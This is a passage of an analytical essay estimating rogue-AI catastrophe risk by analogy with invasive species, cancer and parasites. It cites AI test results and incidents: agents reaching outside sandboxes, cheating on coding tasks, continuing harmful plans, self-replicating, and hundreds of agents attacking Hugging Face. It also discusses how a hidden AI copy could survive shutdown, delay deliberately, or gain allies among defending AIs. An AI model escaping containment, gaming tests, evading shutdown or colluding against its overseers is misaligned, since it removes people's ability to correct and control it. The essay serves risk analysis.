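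OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on these tests. Applying the 2.3% figure to ordinary ChatGPT sessions would therefore be as unsound as applying a rate from plants or birds.

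METR's counts have limits too. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. They also did not examine whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Which steps the rates cover

Although p is a product of steps, these rates can't be multiplied together to estimate it. Multiplying the 3.1% from the sandbox tests by Palisade's 81% gives 2.5%, but the two figures come from different models in different conditions, and the second assumes that a person has ordered the agent to replicate. Neither figure is the chance that a unit passes a step given that it has passed the steps before it.

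Biology does offer counterparts to the AI measurements, but they are mostly counts of partial success:

| AI measurement | What the agents did | Furthest step | Nearest biological count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% and 39%, Claude Mythos tests | Reached outside a weak sandbox | Arise | Healthy cells with a driver mutation |
| 7% alone and 94% after an accepted cheat, Vaid | Cheated on a programming problem | Arise | Hosts infected before and after exposure |
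| 40% to 95%, Wu and colleagues | Continued another agent's harmful plan | Arise | Hosts infected after one contact |
| 6% to 81%, Palisade Research | Copied a model to a vulnerable machine on request | Grow, with the earlier steps supplied | Insects that establish where people release them |
| About 700 agents, METR | Attacked a real company | Limited harm | One outbreak that ended |

None of these corresponds to the 1% of introduced species that become invasive, or to the one cell in 59 trillion that starts a cancer, because those rates cover all or nearly all of the steps from first to last.

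A first step can be far more common than the last one. In the oesophagus, only about one in 7 million driver mutations leads to a cancer. A misbehaviour rate of 3% in an AI test is compatible with a chance of serious harm as small as one in 7 million, or with a much larger one, because nobody has counted how many AI instances have tried to outlast determined defenders, or how far they got.

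## Whether one success is enough for catastrophe

Success means something different for an invasive species, a cancer and a rogue AI. An invasive species usually harms part of an ecosystem and leaves the rest alive. A cancer can kill its host, but the cancer almost always dies too, and doctors can use what they learn to treat the next patient. In the AI outcome that people fear most, everyone would die, and no one would be left to learn from it.

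Let p now be the chance that a unit succeeds in a weaker sense, by spreading and doing some harm. Let h be the chance that such a success would become a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and r the chance that defenders reverse it in time. Then

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − ph(1 − r))^N.

Suppose Np is 10, so we expect ten successes. If h is 5% and defenders reverse 90% of successes (r), the chance of a catastrophe is about 5%. If they reverse only half, it is 22%. Biology offers some evidence about both h and r.

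### How harm varies among successes

Most invasive species are not known to have wiped out another species, even locally. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, report that at least 218 invasive species have caused 1,215 documented local extinctions, in which a native species disappears from one place but may survive elsewhere. Those 218 species are about 6% of the invasive species in the IPBES count, and 0.6% of the established introduced species. If 10% to 25% of introduced species become established, only about one introduced species in 700 to 1,700 is known to have caused a local extinction.

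These few invaders contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16%. If each invader has a 6% chance of causing a local extinction, 11 invaders have about an even chance of causing at least one.

About 90% of the global extinctions in which invaders were a major cause happened on islands, where cats and rats are the most damaging invaders, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Island species often live nowhere else. The Guam flycatcher lived only on Guam, and it went extinct after the brown tree snake spread across the whole island. People live on every continent, which protects humanity from local disasters, but humanity would be more like an island species against a rogue AI that could reach every country through the internet.

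The same invader can also do very different amounts of harm in different places. A comb jelly called the sea walnut ate so much plankton in the Black Sea that it helped cause the collapse of the anchovy population. It has also invaded the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where no such collapse followed. Roy and colleagues conclude that researchers don't understand well what makes the worst cases so bad, so the value of h in one setting is a poor guide to its value in another.

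Cancer is more often fatal. About 40% of Americans are diagnosed with cancer, and a little under 20% die of it. If we count only fatal cancers as successes, the chance per cell falls from one in 59 trillion to roughly one in 130 trillion. Yet cancer has never threatened humanity as a whole, because it nearly always has to start separately in each person.

### When a parasite threatens its whole host species

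A few cancers can spread from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial tumour when they bite each other, and the tumour's living cells grow in the new host. The tumour has survived for decades after the death of the devil it began in. Since people first noticed the disease in 1996, the number of devils has fallen by well over half, and by more than 90% in some areas.

The chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of amphibians, has done even more damage. A global count published in 2019 linked it to declines in at least 501 species, including about 90 that have probably gone extinct. Critics argued that the evidence was weak for many of those species, but scientists agree that the fungus has wiped out some of them.

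These cases test Boudry's remark that parasites almost never kill off their hosts. The usual explanation is that a parasite that kills too many hosts runs out of new ones to infect, so its R falls below 1 and it dies out before the host does.

Tasmanian devils fit Boudry's remark so far, but only narrowly. Some early models predicted their extinction, because the tumour spreads when devils bite each other during mating, which they do even where they are scarce. But the devils have survived, and one genetic analysis estimated that the tumour's reproduction number (R) had fallen from about 3.5 to about 1.

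Boudry is right that parasites rarely destroy their hosts, and about 82% of the species in the 2019 count have survived the chytrid fungus. But a parasite can wipe out a species when it doesn't depend on any one host species. Species that tolerate the chytrid infection keep the fungus going while it kills the last members of a vulnerable species. The snake on Guam was a predator, but it too could eat other animals as the flycatchers ran out.

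A rogue AI that relied on people to run power stations and make computer chips would be like a parasite with only one host. If robots could do that work, the AI could survive without people. Unlike a fungus, an AI might also plan ahead and leave people unharmed until it no longer needed them. The record of parasites is therefore little reassurance about an AI that could come to do without people.

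### How often people reverse an invasion

Attempts to remove invasive animals from islands have usually succeeded. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872. Of the 1,227 attempts that were completed and not followed by reinvasion, 88% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 73% for mice to 96% for stoats and their relatives, and was 82% on islands where people live.

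These figures probably overstate how often people can reverse an invasion for good. The 88% leaves out 167 cases in which the animals came back, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78%. Spatz and colleagues also note that people under-report failures. Many of the islands were tiny, with a median area of about 10 hectares for successful rat eradications.

Other invaders are harder to remove. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, examined 173 campaigns against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases and found that 51% had succeeded. They counted ongoing campaigns as failures, so the final rate may be somewhat higher. Most attempts to remove or contain marine invaders have failed.

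The size of the invaded area makes a large difference. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn describe 53 infestations of weeds that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000:

| Area over which the weed had spread | Eradicated | Still under way | Average work on each completed eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 hours |
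| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 hours |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 hours |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | none completed |

In the three successful cases above 100 hectares, the weeds were widely scattered, and less than one hectare needed treatment in each case. Workers had spent an average of nearly 43,000 hours on each of the four largest infestations without finishing. Enormous effort can still shrink a large invasion. A 45-year campaign in North and South Carolina cost more than $250 million and reduced the area infested by witchweed, a parasitic plant, from 20,000 square kilometres to 28.

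Campaigns also succeed more often when they start early or the invaded area is small. Of the campaigns that Pluess and colleagues studied, 67% succeeded in areas under 4,905 hectares and 33% in larger ones. Among the larger invasions, 47% of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of someone noticing the problem, compared with 15% of those that began later. An algorithm chose these cut-offs to best separate successes from failures, which tends to exaggerate the differences. Countries that respond quickly may also be better prepared in other ways.

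Veitch and Clout list several conditions for eradicating a population. People must be able to reach every member, remove them faster than they reproduce (which keeps R below 1), and prevent a new invasion. Reaching every member may be the hardest condition to meet against AI. Even a few surviving rats might fail to breed, but a single surviving copy of an AI model could start again because it doesn't need a mate.

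The formula for at least one success also gives the chance that defenders miss at least one hidden copy. Suppose they have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy. Their chance of finding all of them is 90% if there are ten copies, 37% if there are 100, and almost zero if there are 1,000. To match the 88% success rate on islands against 1,000 copies, they would need a 99.987% chance of finding each one. Early detection is therefore even more valuable against software that copies itself quickly.

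But defenders of computer networks have tools that people fighting weeds lack. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop many agents at once by isolating one model's weights. If the agents had made full copies of themselves elsewhere, though, OpenAI would have had to find those copies too.

People also got better at eradication by failing and trying again. Over about 40 years, New Zealanders went from clearing Norway rats off very small islands to attempting the same on islands of 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times as large. Defenders could learn from small AI incidents in the same way, but not from a catastrophe that nobody survived.

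### Harm that appears late

Early detection is difficult because an invader may do little visible harm at first. According to an analysis cited in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, trees introduced to Europe took an average of 170 years to start spreading outside cultivation, and shrubs took 131. These estimates are rough because they compare the dates of old planting lists with those of the first published records of wild plants. Delays also vary widely. *Darwin's naturalization hypothesis does not explain the spread of nonnative weed species* cites ranges of 24 to 54 years for grasses and other herbs, and 30 to 50 years for trees in the tropics.

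Some of the delay is just the slow start of exponential growth, which *Population growth lags in introduced species* calls an *inherent lag*. In other cases, a species stays rare until something changes, such as when an animal that spreads its seeds arrives or a competitor is removed.

These delays make a recent count of failures too optimistic. Suppose the total number of units ever introduced doubles every D years, and harm takes L years to appear. The share that has had enough time to cause visible harm is then

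2^(−L/D).

If the total number of AI instances ever run doubled every six months and harm took a year to appear, only a quarter of those instances would have started long enough ago for any harm to show. A true rate of one harmful instance in a million would look like one in four million. With a two-year delay, it would look like one in 16 million. The observed rate is furthest below the true rate when the number of instances is growing fastest, which is also when people most need an accurate rate.

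An instance can do harm a year after it shuts down only if it leaves something behind, such as a hidden copy or a flaw in a program it wrote. A rogue AI might also delay deliberately. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares rogue AI systems to people planning a revolution, who mostly hold off attacking until they see a real chance of winning.

### One hidden system against many defenders

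A scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, ended in defeat by a single hidden AI. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. In the exercise, an AI went rogue so openly that nobody could miss the warning. Governments agreed to shut AI down and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent system was hiding on a few computers.

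The players largely agreed that this system would probably regain power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. This was their judgment when the game ended, so it is evidence only of what informed people expect to happen. It also depends on a very capable AI being able to run on a few ordinary machines and obtain more computing power after everyone had unplugged the servers. Today's most capable models need far more hardware than that.

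The players switched off every AI, which also removed the systems most able to fight back. Karnofsky similarly argues that in a world with few AI systems running, a single rogue could make many copies of itself with little competition for servers. That suggests keeping well-behaved AI running so that it can outnumber and contain the rogue. Boudry's optimism about feral AI depends on such defenders.

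Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a condition under which outnumbering a rogue AI would be enough. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something equivalent. The group would then gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence it could use for whatever it turned out to want.

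Suppose a rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the rest with the help of loyal AI. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rogue. If every group uses its resources as well as the rogue does, the rogue ends up with only 1% of the influence.

The assumption could fail in several ways. Wei Dai argued in a reply to Christiano that an AI that defers to its users will also respect their mistakes, and that people may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that a deferential AI could still gather resources for its users, because they would want that on reflection. He suggested that developers would train it to imitate an even smarter AI that knew as much as any rogue about which resources were useful. This works only if developers can build that smarter AI and trust it. Christiano also worried that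 people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would raise the rogue's share above 1%.

The assumption is also about influence, and a small share of influence might be enough to kill a great many people. If a rogue AI with 1% of influence released an engineered virus, the people with the other 99% could not protect anyone by releasing another virus. They would need a defence that worked against the first one, and defence may be harder than attack.

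Karnofsky raises a different problem: the AI systems expected to defend people might join the rogue AI. The company that built the first human-level AI could have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. If AI systems around the world coordinated against people, having many companies and governments with their own AI would not create a balance of power. Such a mass revolt is a separate danger from one rogue instance facing loyal defenders.

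The four positions make different assumptions about how far ahead the rogue is and how quickly defenders can respond:

| Position | The rogue's advantage | The defenders' response |
|---|---|---|
| Washington exercise | Much more intelligent than anyone left to oppose it | People take months to shut AI down, and no AI helps them |
| Karnofsky | Human-level ability, but huge numbers acting together | People can't shut down every site before the AI systems secure some of their own |
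| Strategy-stealing assumption | No better than people at turning resources into influence | People and loyal AI can match each strategy in time |
| Boudry | Slight at most | Loyal AI hunts the rogue continually |

A rogue AI can overcome even a large disadvantage in resources if it grows faster than its opponents. Suppose loyal AI systems begin with 1,000 times the rogue's resources and double them every two months. If the rogue doubles its resources every month, it catches up in about 20 months. It never catches up if it grows no faster than they do. In the Washington exercise, the defenders gave up their lead by switching off all their AI.

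Keeping loyal AI running has its own risk, because the defenders might share the rogue's flaw. If there is a 10% chance that they do and would all join the rogue, the chance of containing it is at most 90%, however many defenders there are. Using several independently trained models would reduce this risk. Even copies of one model might not all change sides. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, though they did not stop it.
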